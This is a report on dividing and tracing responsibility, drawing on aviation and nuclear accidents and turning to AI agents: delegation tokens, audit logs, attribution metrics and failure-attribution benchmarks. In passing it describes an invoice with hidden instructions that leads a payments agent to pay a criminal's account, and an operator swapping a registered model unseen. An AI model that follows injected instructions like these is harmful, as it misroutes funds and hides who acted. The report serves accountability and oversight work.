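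A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The investigators thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. They attributed the accident to the inconsistent rules, the controller's late instruction, the crew's descent against the advisory, and management's tolerance of single staffing.

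Even the identity of the pilot in command was unclear. The airline's papers named the captain in the left-hand seat, while papers from the Russian aviation ministry named the instructor on the right. The investigators concluded that it was the instructor and didn't include the confusion among the causes.

Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS regardless of contrary instructions, and that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times. ICAO then consulted governments on stronger wording and made the priority of TCAS part of its procedures.

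#### The convictions

In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller, Peter Nielsen. But in September 2007 a Swiss court gave one-year suspended sentences to three managers at Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre. Prosecutors had accused eight Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, and the court acquitted four of them. Swissinfo reported that the court thought the collision could have been avoided if two controllers had been on duty.

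The eighth, who was in charge of the maintenance work, received a fine. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reported the penalty as 13,500 Swiss francs and 90 days in jail, while The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reported it as 150 francs. Swiss courts set some fines as a number of daily payments, and 90 payments of 150 francs come to 13,500, so both articles probably describe the same penalty.

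The managers had blamed the controllers. The judge, Rainer Hohler, wouldn't let any of the accused rely on "the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster". The convictions show that individuals can still be blamed in an organisation with many defined roles, and that they needn't be the people at the controls. However, the court took five years to reach this result, and Nielsen had died by then.

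### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

At Überlingen, one person had too many jobs. With the Boeing 737 MAX, knowledge of a flight-control function called MCAS was spread across so many people that hardly anyone had all of it. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

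Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees at a time. They later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the certification in 2019. It found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and knew too little to assess the function independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were approving parts of the design on the FAA's behalf.

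The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its own findings in September 2020. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. Some of the employees with delegated authority knew about the test but didn't report it to the FAA.

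Airline pilots knew the least about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who dealt with training agreed, without knowing how powerful MCAS had become. A Lion Air captain therefore had final authority over an aircraft containing a system he had never heard of.

#### What one crew didn't tell the next

In October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash and identified nine contributing factors, several of which were poor handovers. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and Lion Air's mechanics fitted it the day before the crash. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but their log entry didn't mention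 the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight or that they had switched off the motor, so the mechanics and the following morning's crew had no way of knowing how serious the fault was.

The captain on the last flight countered MCAS more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how he had been keeping the nose up, and the first officer's corrections were too small. Aviation has rules for logging faults and procedures for handing over control, but they work only if people pass on what they know, and this captain could describe how the aircraft was moving but not why.

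After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a correction, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia three months after the analysis.

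#### Who answered for it

Every post in this chain was filled, and much of the process followed the rules. The inquiries don't identify anyone who had both the job of understanding MCAS as a whole, from the sensor to the pilot's reaction, and the authority to stop it. Such a person might have noticed that the engineers' assumptions about pilots depended on knowledge that the manual left out.

Prosecutors charged one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had agreed a year earlier to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred its own prosecution.

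In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose to the FAA and required them to have safety management systems. Under Part 5 of the eCFR, a company that both designs and builds an aircraft must now name an accountable executive and send the FAA a summary of its employees' confidential reports every six months. Manufacturers that held the relevant certificates in May 2024 have until 28 May 2027 to put the full system in place.

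## How civil nuclear power divides responsibility

The law gives the company that holds a nuclear power plant's operating licence *prime responsibility* for safety, and the company keeps that responsibility however many suppliers, contractors and shift workers have duties of their own. In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer, airline and air traffic service share responsibility for a flight, and none of them is in charge of the others. The nuclear industry combines the licence holder's responsibility with defined roles, and in an emergency it also relies on one identifiable person.

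### Prime responsibility

Article 9 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a treaty adopted in 1994, requires each member country to give the licence holder prime responsibility for a plant's safety and to make sure the licence holder meets it. The Convention defines a licence as authorisation "to have the responsibility" for stages such as design, construction and operation, so a company that accepts a licence also accepts the responsibility.

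The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards, adds in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) that the licence holder can't delegate this responsibility. Designers, builders and carriers have legal and professional duties, but these don't reduce the licence holder's. A company that runs a plant without a licence is still responsible. The EU's nuclear safety directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)790* (2008), also forbids delegation. A 2014 amendment makes the licence holder responsible for work by contractors and subcontractors that could affect safety.

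If a contractor fits the wrong valve, the regulator can act against the plant's operator without working out what the contract said. The operator needs enough expertise to check the contractor's work, and the IAEA lists checking the design and quality of equipment among the licence holder's duties.

Nuclear regulation also has a counterpart to the orphaned agent, the *orphan source*, which is radioactive material outside regulatory control, perhaps because someone lost, stole or abandoned it. The IAEA expects governments to provide for controlling these sources, so there is a fallback when nobody else is responsible.

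The licence holder has prime responsibility, but it must also appoint individuals to carry out specific tasks, such as closing a valve during a night shift. Regulators prescribe many of these posts.

### The people on shift

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the plants and the people at the controls. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from 2013, describes the usual posts, though job titles vary between companies.

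| Post | Personal licence | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Shift manager | Senior operator | Takes charge of the whole plant and declares emergencies |
| Unit supervisor | Senior operator | Directs the operators of one reactor |
| Operator at the controls | Operator | Watches the control panels and makes routine adjustments |
| Second operator | Operator | Runs tests and deals with other work that would distract the first |
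| Shift technical adviser | None required | Advises the crew when something abnormal happens |
| Non-licensed operators | None | Run and inspect equipment outside the control room |

The federal licence conditions in eCFR require every shift at a single-reactor plant to include at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators while the reactor is running. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. When the reactor is cold or refuelling, the minimum falls to one senior operator and one operator. If someone is unexpectedly absent, a plant may fall below the minimum for up to two hours if it immediately starts looking for a replacement.

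The NRC's example crew for one running reactor has twelve people, partly because a plant also needs staff to fight fires and to operate equipment by hand during a fire. Someone assigned to help shut down the reactor can't also serve in the fire brigade, so planners have to count the jobs that might need doing at the same time. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the controller in Zurich was responsible for several such jobs alone.

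A post can fall empty even when there are enough people on the roster. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes an incident at the Byron plant in Illinois in October 1993, when one reactor was at full power and the other was shut down. The senior operator in charge of the shared control room handed over to a colleague and went on a tour of the plant. The colleague accepted the post but then left to look into an equipment problem, and for about 22 minutes there was no senior operator in the room. The operators noticed only when someone rang to speak to the first senior operator.

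Crews have rules intended to prevent this. NRC guidance calls for a written procedure that defines what the outgoing operator must tell the incoming one and what they must both acknowledge. At a typical plant, each person stays until someone else has taken over all of their duties.

#### A licence in one person's name

Another part of the federal rules in eCFR requires a personal licence for everyone who works as an operator or senior operator. The licence expires after six years, and its holder must keep training, pass an annual test, and work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every quarter. Anyone who works fewer shifts needs 40 hours of supervised work, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming the post.

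The licence makes an individual answerable to the regulator and ensures that the individual still knows the job. A register of agents usually makes the owner answerable only within the company, and doesn't ensure that the owner understands the agent. The wholesaler's head of finance could remain the payments agent's owner for years without ever looking at how it works.

The United States has begun to loosen these rules for new kinds of plant. The newer regulations in Part 53 let a company propose its own staffing plan. Under the version in eCFR, the plan must explain how operators will get help from an engineer who knows the plant in situations their training and procedures don't cover. This preserves the purpose of the technical adviser without requiring a dedicated adviser on every shift.

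#### Who may change things, and who may stop them

Operators need the unit supervisor's approval to change the reactor's power, except in an emergency. A second licensed operator checks the action, and a senior operator supervises it. But if the reactor's safety is in danger, the operator at the controls can shut it down without asking anyone. In Microsoft's system, an agent's sponsor has a similar one-way power.

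Crews may also silence a faulty alarm that keeps going off, because it distracts them and can hide a real one. The unit supervisor first decides that the alarm is a nuisance. The crew then works out what it will miss without the alarm, arranges other checks where necessary and keeps the alarm on a list until someone repairs it. The administrator at the wholesaler had a similar problem with the warnings about near matches, but nobody had set up any of these steps.

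Plants also review the combined effect of the faults their operators are working around. Ten small faults might each be tolerable, yet together they could leave an operator too busy to deal with an accident. The York researchers found the same kind of overload when they added up the diabetes doctor's duties.

### Escalation against the clock

#### Operating limits

Each plant's licence includes *technical specifications*, which state the conditions for running the reactor and what the crew must do if the plant doesn't meet one. At many American plants with two emergency diesel generators, for example, the crew has 72 hours to repair a failed generator. If the crew misses that deadline, it must shut down the reactor within six hours and bring it to a cold state within 36 hours.

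The shift manager decides whether the generator counts as working, but has no discretion over the deadline. This protects the shift manager from a plant director who wants to keep selling electricity for one more day. In unusual cases, shutting down would bring no safety benefit and might disturb the plant. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the regulator, which doesn't profit from keeping the plant running, can then choose not to enforce the limit for a time.

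#### Four classes of emergency

American plants sort more serious problems into four classes:

| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | The plant's level of safety may have fallen |
| Alert | The plant's level of safety has fallen substantially, or could |
| Site area emergency | Equipment needed to protect the public has failed or is likely to fail |
| General emergency | Serious damage to the reactor core has happened or is imminent, and radioactive material could escape |

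Each plant fixes the triggers in advance. Losing all alternating-current power for 15 minutes, for example, normally means a site area emergency. The crew doesn't have to work up through the classes, and can declare a general emergency at once. The rules then set a timetable:

1. The shift manager declares the emergency within 15 minutes of the point at which the crew could have seen that the plant had reached a trigger.
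2. The plant notifies state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration.
3. It notifies the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration.
4. The shift manager acts as emergency director until a designated senior manager arrives and takes over.

The first time limit starts when the information becomes available, so a crew can't gain time by being slow to look at it. Many rules that base duties on knowledge lack this protection.

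These arrangements may change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. Power Magazine reported that the package of 17 measures also covers emergency preparedness. By late October the agency had finalised only one major change to its reactor rules under the presidential order behind the proposal. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes that change, which concerns the use of government test data in licence applications.

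#### Decisions that the director can't hand over

An emergency director has dozens of helpers, who estimate radiation doses, make phone calls and send out repair teams. Some decisions must stay with the director. Joint guidance from the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency tells plants to list them in their emergency plans, and says that they must include the decisions to notify the authorities and to recommend measures such as evacuation. Plants commonly add the choice of emergency class and permission for workers to receive more radiation than usual. (The IAEA accepts such extra doses only with the worker's informed consent and up to a limit fixed beforehand.)

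The director recommends an evacuation, but state or local officials order it. Plant staff know what the reactor might do, while the officials know about the roads and hospitals and can give instructions to the public.

The director's responsibility is narrower than that of an agent's named owner. The director answers for a short list of decisions during one emergency and has a staff to supply the information. Everyone also knows when the job passes to someone else.

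#### Breaking the rules in an emergency

Because no plan covers everything, sections 50.54(x) and (y) allow a licensee to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no permitted action that would protect people equally well. At a working reactor, a senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the action first. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarified that no one of lower rank can approve it. The licensee must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

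The power resembles a pilot's emergency authority, except that an operator at the controls needs a superior's approval. The people who hold it are already in the building, so nobody has to wait to reach a director. For plants under Part 53, eCFR lets some operators without a senior licence give that approval.

### The design authority

A plant can run for sixty years, and by then the engineers who designed it have retired and some of its suppliers have closed or merged. In 2003 an advisory group to the IAEA recommended that every operator have a *design authority*, a formal body that understands the whole plant's design and the reasons behind it. It must approve changes that affect the design. Suppliers that know particular parts best can act as "responsible designers" for those parts, under formal agreements, but the design authority maintains its understanding of the whole design.

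Suppose a plant wants to replace the motor on a cooling pump with a more efficient model that draws a larger current when it starts. The pump's supplier may be right that the motor suits the pump. But in a power cut, the emergency generator has to start several pumps, and the new motor might overload it. Neither the pump's supplier nor the generator's supplier has any reason to check for this, but the design authority does.

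Boeing needed something similar for MCAS. On a much smaller scale, the wholesaler needed someone to consider the vendor's update and the disabled check together.

A design authority is only useful if the operator pays for enough engineers to question what suppliers say, and if those engineers are free to disagree with their own company. American rules already require that the people who check quality at a plant have this freedom, with enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule pressure.

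### Why the operator pays, whoever was at fault

If a defective pump causes a nuclear accident, the pump's maker will usually pay nothing to the people whose land is contaminated. Nuclear liability treaties direct all claims to the plant's operator, an arrangement lawyers call *channelling*. The operator is strictly liable, but in return a country may cap the amount. The operator must have insurance or other funds to cover its liability up to a set sum. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose written contract with it says so, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

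The main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. The UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) reproduces a later treaty intended to increase the compensation available.

The United States achieves much the same result in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an injured person can sue a supplier, but the plant's insurance covers whoever turns out to be liable. The first $500 million comes from insurance for the site. If damages exceed that, every company with a large reactor contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

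American operators also need up to $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleaning up their own site. After a serious accident, that money must go to making the reactor safe before the company or its lenders can use any of it.

#### The reasons for channelling

Victims know whom to claim against and don't have to work out which of hundreds of suppliers made the mistake. The arrangement also makes better use of insurance. If the makers of the pump, the valves and the control system each had to insure against the same accident, insurers would have to set aside money several times over for a single disaster. A company with a $2 million contract for pumps would probably refuse the work if a mistake could cost it billions.

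#### Does it make suppliers careless?

Critics say a pump maker has less reason to be careful if it won't pay for an accident. Supporters reply that the operator, which will pay, can demand tests and put penalties in the contract, and that a supplier of bad pumps will lose customers. The reply is convincing, but less so when there is only one supplier or when the supplier knows much more about the product than the operator does, as a software vendor often does.

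In 2010, India tried a different rule, passing a law that let operators recover compensation from the suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed out of the Indian market, and Parliament repealed that right in December 2025. Suppliers clearly value protection from liability, but serious accidents are so rare that it's hard to tell whether that protection affects the quality of their work.

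*Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), points out another drawback of the cap, which is that it limits the compensation without limiting the harm. Victims or taxpayers bear whatever exceeds the cap, so the operator has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. But removing the cap doesn't ensure that the operator can pay. Japan put no limit on an operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover per site. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much, and the government had to support the operator so that it could pay.

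Channelling decides only who compensates victims. Designers and contractors keep their safety duties, and a regulator can still act against them. A country can therefore direct every claim to one organisation and still divide the work of preventing accidents among many.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The adviser's post and the minimum crew both date from after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. An indicator light showed only whether the valve had electric power to hold it open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.

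Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. One instrument made it seem that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the core melted. Very little radioactive material escaped, and a presidential commission expected the effects on people's physical health to be negligible.

#### A warning that nobody passed on

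The commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. It found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But they were all licensed and had followed their training. The commission blamed that training, along with confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Given all these faults, it was convinced that such an accident "was eventually inevitable".

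The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps, though the reactor was at low power and nobody was hurt. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its customers. Colleagues in another department questioned the proposed instructions and got no answer, and the warning hadn't gone out when the accident happened eighteen months later.

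The company running Three Mile Island was responsible for the plant's safety, but the manufacturer had the information that its operators needed. Making one company primarily responsible can't make up for a supplier failing to report faults, so suppliers also need a duty to report them. US rules now require companies that build plants or supply important parts to assess possible defects and report serious ones to the NRC.

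#### New posts and new procedures

The emergency response was also slow. The station manager declared a general emergency more than three hours after the accident began. Two days later, NRC officials in Washington misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. After hours of contradictory advice, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

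The NRC then changed how crews work:

- It created the post of shift technical adviser, so that someone who understood reactor physics could assess the situation independently while the others ran the plant.
- Plants rewrote their emergency procedures to start from symptoms, such as falling pressure. Operators no longer had to identify the broken part before they could respond.
- A rule of July 1983 set the minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators, as the NRC recounts in guidance on newer plants.

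The adviser's post shows how cost can weaken a safeguard. Many plants now give the job to a senior operator with extra training, who is well qualified but may be less independent of the rest of the crew than a dedicated adviser.

The NRC credits the reforms with significantly better human performance. Its training manual also reports an analysis that attributed three out of four significant events at commercial plants between 1995 and 1999 to human error. The two claims are compatible because reforms can reduce the number of events without changing what causes the rest, but neither measures how much the new posts contributed.

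### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) held the licence and so had prime responsibility. Two official inquiries, one for Japan's parliament (the Diet) and one for the government, published their final reports in July 2012.

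#### A regulator without enough distance

In 2008 TEPCO's calculations showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was prepared for 5.7 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and TEPCO gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety calls for an "effective separation" between the two functions.

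The Diet's commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. All the posts existed, but the people in them had reasons not to challenge each other. An advisory group to the IAEA has since argued that safety depends on the licence holder, the regulator and outside stakeholders all being strong.

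#### Who was in charge during the accident?

Japan had a plan for nuclear emergencies, but much of it broke down within hours.

| Task | Who should have done it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | The prime minister, on the regulator's advice | TEPCO reported that emergency cooling had failed at 16:45, and the declaration followed at 19:03 |
| Coordinate the response | A centre about five kilometres from the plant | The centre lost most of its communications and had no filters against radiation, so its staff left on 15 March |
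| Order an evacuation | The prime minister, in coordination with local authorities | The prefecture ordered people within two kilometres to leave at 20:50, and the prime minister extended this to three kilometres at 21:23 |
| Run the plant | The site superintendent, with support from TEPCO's headquarters | The prime minister's office phoned the superintendent directly, and the prime minister flew to the site the next morning |

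The Diet's commission found that the prime minister's office had confused the chain of command and taken up the time of people trying to save the reactors. But TEPCO's headquarters and the regulator had given the office little useful information, and ministers stepped in partly because they didn't know whom to trust.

On the evening of 12 March, workers began pumping seawater into Unit 1. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned the superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because the politicians were still discussing it. TEPCO's headquarters agreed. Yoshida announced the order over the video link, but he had already told his staff to ignore it, and they kept pumping. The person who understood the reactor best probably made the right decision, but he had to deceive his superiors to carry it out. American rules at least specify in advance who can approve an emergency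 action and which decisions stay with the emergency director.

Information also failed to travel within the plant. Unit 1 had a backup cooling system that could run without electric pumps. The government's inquiry found that none of the operators on duty had ever used it. They shut it off during the evening, but emergency staff elsewhere on the site and in Tokyo still believed it was working.

#### Who answered for it

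Japan set up an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister can still give orders in a nuclear emergency, but can't overrule the authority's technical judgements about a plant's safety.

TEPCO compensated victims, as channelling requires. In 2016 a Tokyo court dismissed a claim by several thousand people against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's former executives, but citizens' panels forced a trial of three of them for negligence. The court acquitted all three in 2019. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive. Shareholders won a separate order for four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, but the Tokyo High Court overturned it in June 2025.

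## Whether an agent's actions can be traced to a person

After an aviation or reactor accident, investigators can usually find out quickly who was on duty, because rosters, licences and signatures carry people's names. An AI agent's actions leave no such record unless somebody sets up a way to keep one. The wholesaler's register may list the head of finance as the owner of its payments agent, but that doesn't help the haulier if nobody can tell which agent sent the money. Dividing responsibility among defined roles depends on the same records, because someone has to work out who failed to do their part.

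Finding out who authorised an action (principal attribution) depends mostly on record-keeping, and a single company can already do it fairly well. It is harder to find out which agent or step caused a failure (causal attribution), and even a perfect log may not show the cause.

### From a payment back to a clerk

To trace the missing €40,000 to the clerk who asked for the payment, an investigator needs records that the wholesaler's systems made on Thursday, while the agents were running. Tracing the payment this way requires five things.

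The payments sub-agent needs an identity that no other instance shares. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the standards for this in *AI Identity* and rated SPIFFE the most mature. With SPIFFE, when an agent starts, a program on the same machine checks its software image and the account it runs under, then issues it a short-lived certificate. Thousands of instances can each get one without anyone enrolling them by hand.

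A record has to connect that identity to a principal. A register that lists an owner for every identity is enough. A draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would instead put the connection in the credential. Both methods produce what Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call thin identity.

The agent also needs a *delegation token*, a signed digital pass that names who is acting for whom. Without one, companies often let the agent use the clerk's own login, and the bank's log then records the payment as the clerk's, with no mention of an agent. Under the "on-behalf-of" method, the agent presents its own credential together with the clerk's token, and the company's authorisation server issues a new token that names the two separately. If the clerk has gone home, the server can send a request to her phone so that the payment still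 has a recorded approval. Otsuka and colleagues doubt, however, that people could keep up with the number of requests agents would send. The token should also work only with a private key that the agent holds, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it to take actions that would be traced to the clerk.

Permissions should narrow at each handoff. The clerk may pay any supplier, her instance may pay this week's invoices, and the payments sub-agent may pay each of those invoices into one listed account. No agent can pass on more authority than it received. These limits would have kept the haulier's money from going to the wrong account, provided the listed account was correct. They also help with tracing, because a payment beyond the clerk's authority can't belong to a valid chain that starts with her.

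Finally, the token has to stop working. It can expire after minutes or hours, and if a key leaks, the issuer can notify every service that accepts the token without waiting for it to expire. Some companies give the agent a reference instead of the real credential. A secure store exchanges the reference for permission to make a single call, and cancelling the reference cuts the agent off. The records have to be kept after the token or reference stops working, because the haulier didn't phone until five days after the payment.

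None of this is speculative. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already runs a combination of these standards in production.

### Where the trail breaks

The link between an action and a person probably breaks most often because several agents share one credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys (passwords for software) and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for exact percentages, but the practice is clearly widespread. If twelve agents share a key, the bank can't tell from its log which of the twelve acted.

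An agent that serves many people causes a subtler problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that when users share an agent's stored state, material from one user's work can end up in another's even without an attacker. Suppose a buyer tells the wholesaler's purchasing agent on Monday that a supplier has new bank details, but gets a digit wrong, and the agent saves a note. On Wednesday a colleague asks the agent to pay that supplier, and the money goes to the account in the note. The delegation token correctly names the colleague, who did nothing wrong. To find the buyer, an investigator would need to know where the note came from.

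An agent with a distinct identity still can't be traced to a person if it is orphaned or never had a registered owner. Stricter rules can make this worse. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when a company blocks agents that lack official credentials, employees with useful but unregistered agents tend to run them elsewhere, where no log records them.

Even complete records can also be impossible to connect. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Otsuka and colleagues list several weaknesses in how it handles authority, including that records of tool use are scattered across separate logs and that a tool call carries no reference to the request or approval behind it. An investigator might find the clerk's request in one log and the payment in another, with only the time of day to link them.

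A complete trail can still be misleading. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a criminal's account and the agent follows them, every credential remains valid and the records trace the payment to the clerk using the agent, even though the clerk asked for something else.

### Proof after several handoffs

OAuth, the standard most online services use for delegated access, handles a single handoff well. But Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that at the third or fourth handoff, no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which person had authorised which agent to take which action.

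They give two reasons. No widely used token carries a chain of delegations that outsiders can check. Services also have no common vocabulary for permissions, so a computer can't determine whether "settle invoices" in one company's system is narrower than "make payments" in another's. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft would fill part of the gap, but at the time of the review its security section still read "TODO Security".

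Courts don't need cryptographic proof to assign liability. They regularly do so on the basis of contracts, emails, ordinary logs and witnesses. Inside one company, a single authorisation server can also track every handoff. Otsuka and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that when an agent three handoffs along causes harm, liability may be "untraceable to any responsible human party". The lack of cryptographic proof matters most between companies that don't trust each other's logs, and when a service must decide within a second whether to accept an agent's claim to be acting for someone.

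Standards bodies are working on agent identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the subject. It covers authentication, authorisation, governance, defences against hidden instructions, and records that prevent a party from later denying what it did, but it gives no guidance on implementation. That same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to develop standards that work across different companies' agents. In August, Reid and colleagues wrote that their recommended controls depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including agent identity standards.

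Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, want an agent's identity to cover more than the running process. They propose tying each agent to a human principal through time-limited delegation, and to fingerprints of its model and behaviour. They worry that an operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then quietly swap the model. This would also leave a named owner answering for a different agent.

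### Measuring how much of the trail survives

Nian and colleagues offer two measures of how well a record supports tracing. Both start from the chain of responsibility behind an action, listed from the agent that acted back to the original principal. For the haulier's payment, the chain has four links: the payments sub-agent, the clerk's instance, the clerk and the wholesaler.

- *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain.
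- *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links that an auditor can recover, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose an auditor examines ten payments, each with a four-link chain. Six have records showing all four links, and the other four have records showing only the sub-agent that sent the money. Completeness is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Mean depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 10 = 2.8.

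The auditor has found no human at all in four cases, although a mean depth of 2.8 can give the impression that the records lead most of the way to the principal. The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the records showed three links for eight payments and two links for the other two, mean depth would still be 2.8 and completeness would be zero, but the auditor would have found the clerk in eight cases instead of the original six. A company that mainly wants a person's name should therefore also count how many chains reach a human, which neither measure does directly.

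Small gaps in recording add up when a task passes through many handoffs. If there are five handoffs and the systems record each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a full record is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten handoffs, it falls to about 60%. To get a full record of five handoffs 95% of the time, the systems would have to record each one about 99% of the time.

In practice, gaps are unlikely to be independent. If one supplier keeps no logs, every chain that passes through it will break, but the others may be complete. That is easier to fix than scattered gaps, because the wholesaler knows which supplier to complain to.

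#### What current tools can recover

Nian and colleagues tested a gate that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the model takes a second or more to respond. The records identified the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so tracing an action to a person remains unsolved even in the researchers' own tool.

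Researchers have also tested ways for an auditor to trace text to an agent when the logs are gone. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In the hardest test, with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time, though rival methods reached at most about 4%. The method works only if someone built in the signal beforehand, and it identifies an agent rather than a person.

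The people who keep the log may have reasons to change it. At the wholesaler, the administrator who switched off the check might well have access to the records that show it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering on four levels: none, a log that allows only additions, a log in which each entry is mathematically tied to the one before, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. A signature can't show that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

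The researchers acknowledge that all this evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they haven't yet done a complete audit of one deployed system. They also note that detailed records can conflict with privacy law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

Even a perfect delegation record wouldn't show why the money went to the wrong company. Finding the mistake in a log with hundreds of steps by several agents takes hours, so researchers have tried to get AI models to do it.

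Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started this line of work with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a dataset called Who&When, where each log is labelled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

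Results have improved considerably since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following recurring numbers or phrases and handoffs between agents, so that the model closely reads only the steps that fed into the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 1,140 hand-labelled failures. Its logs average 156 steps, compared with about 22 in Who&When.

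| Test | Method and model | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Whole log given to Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | The benchmark team's own method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

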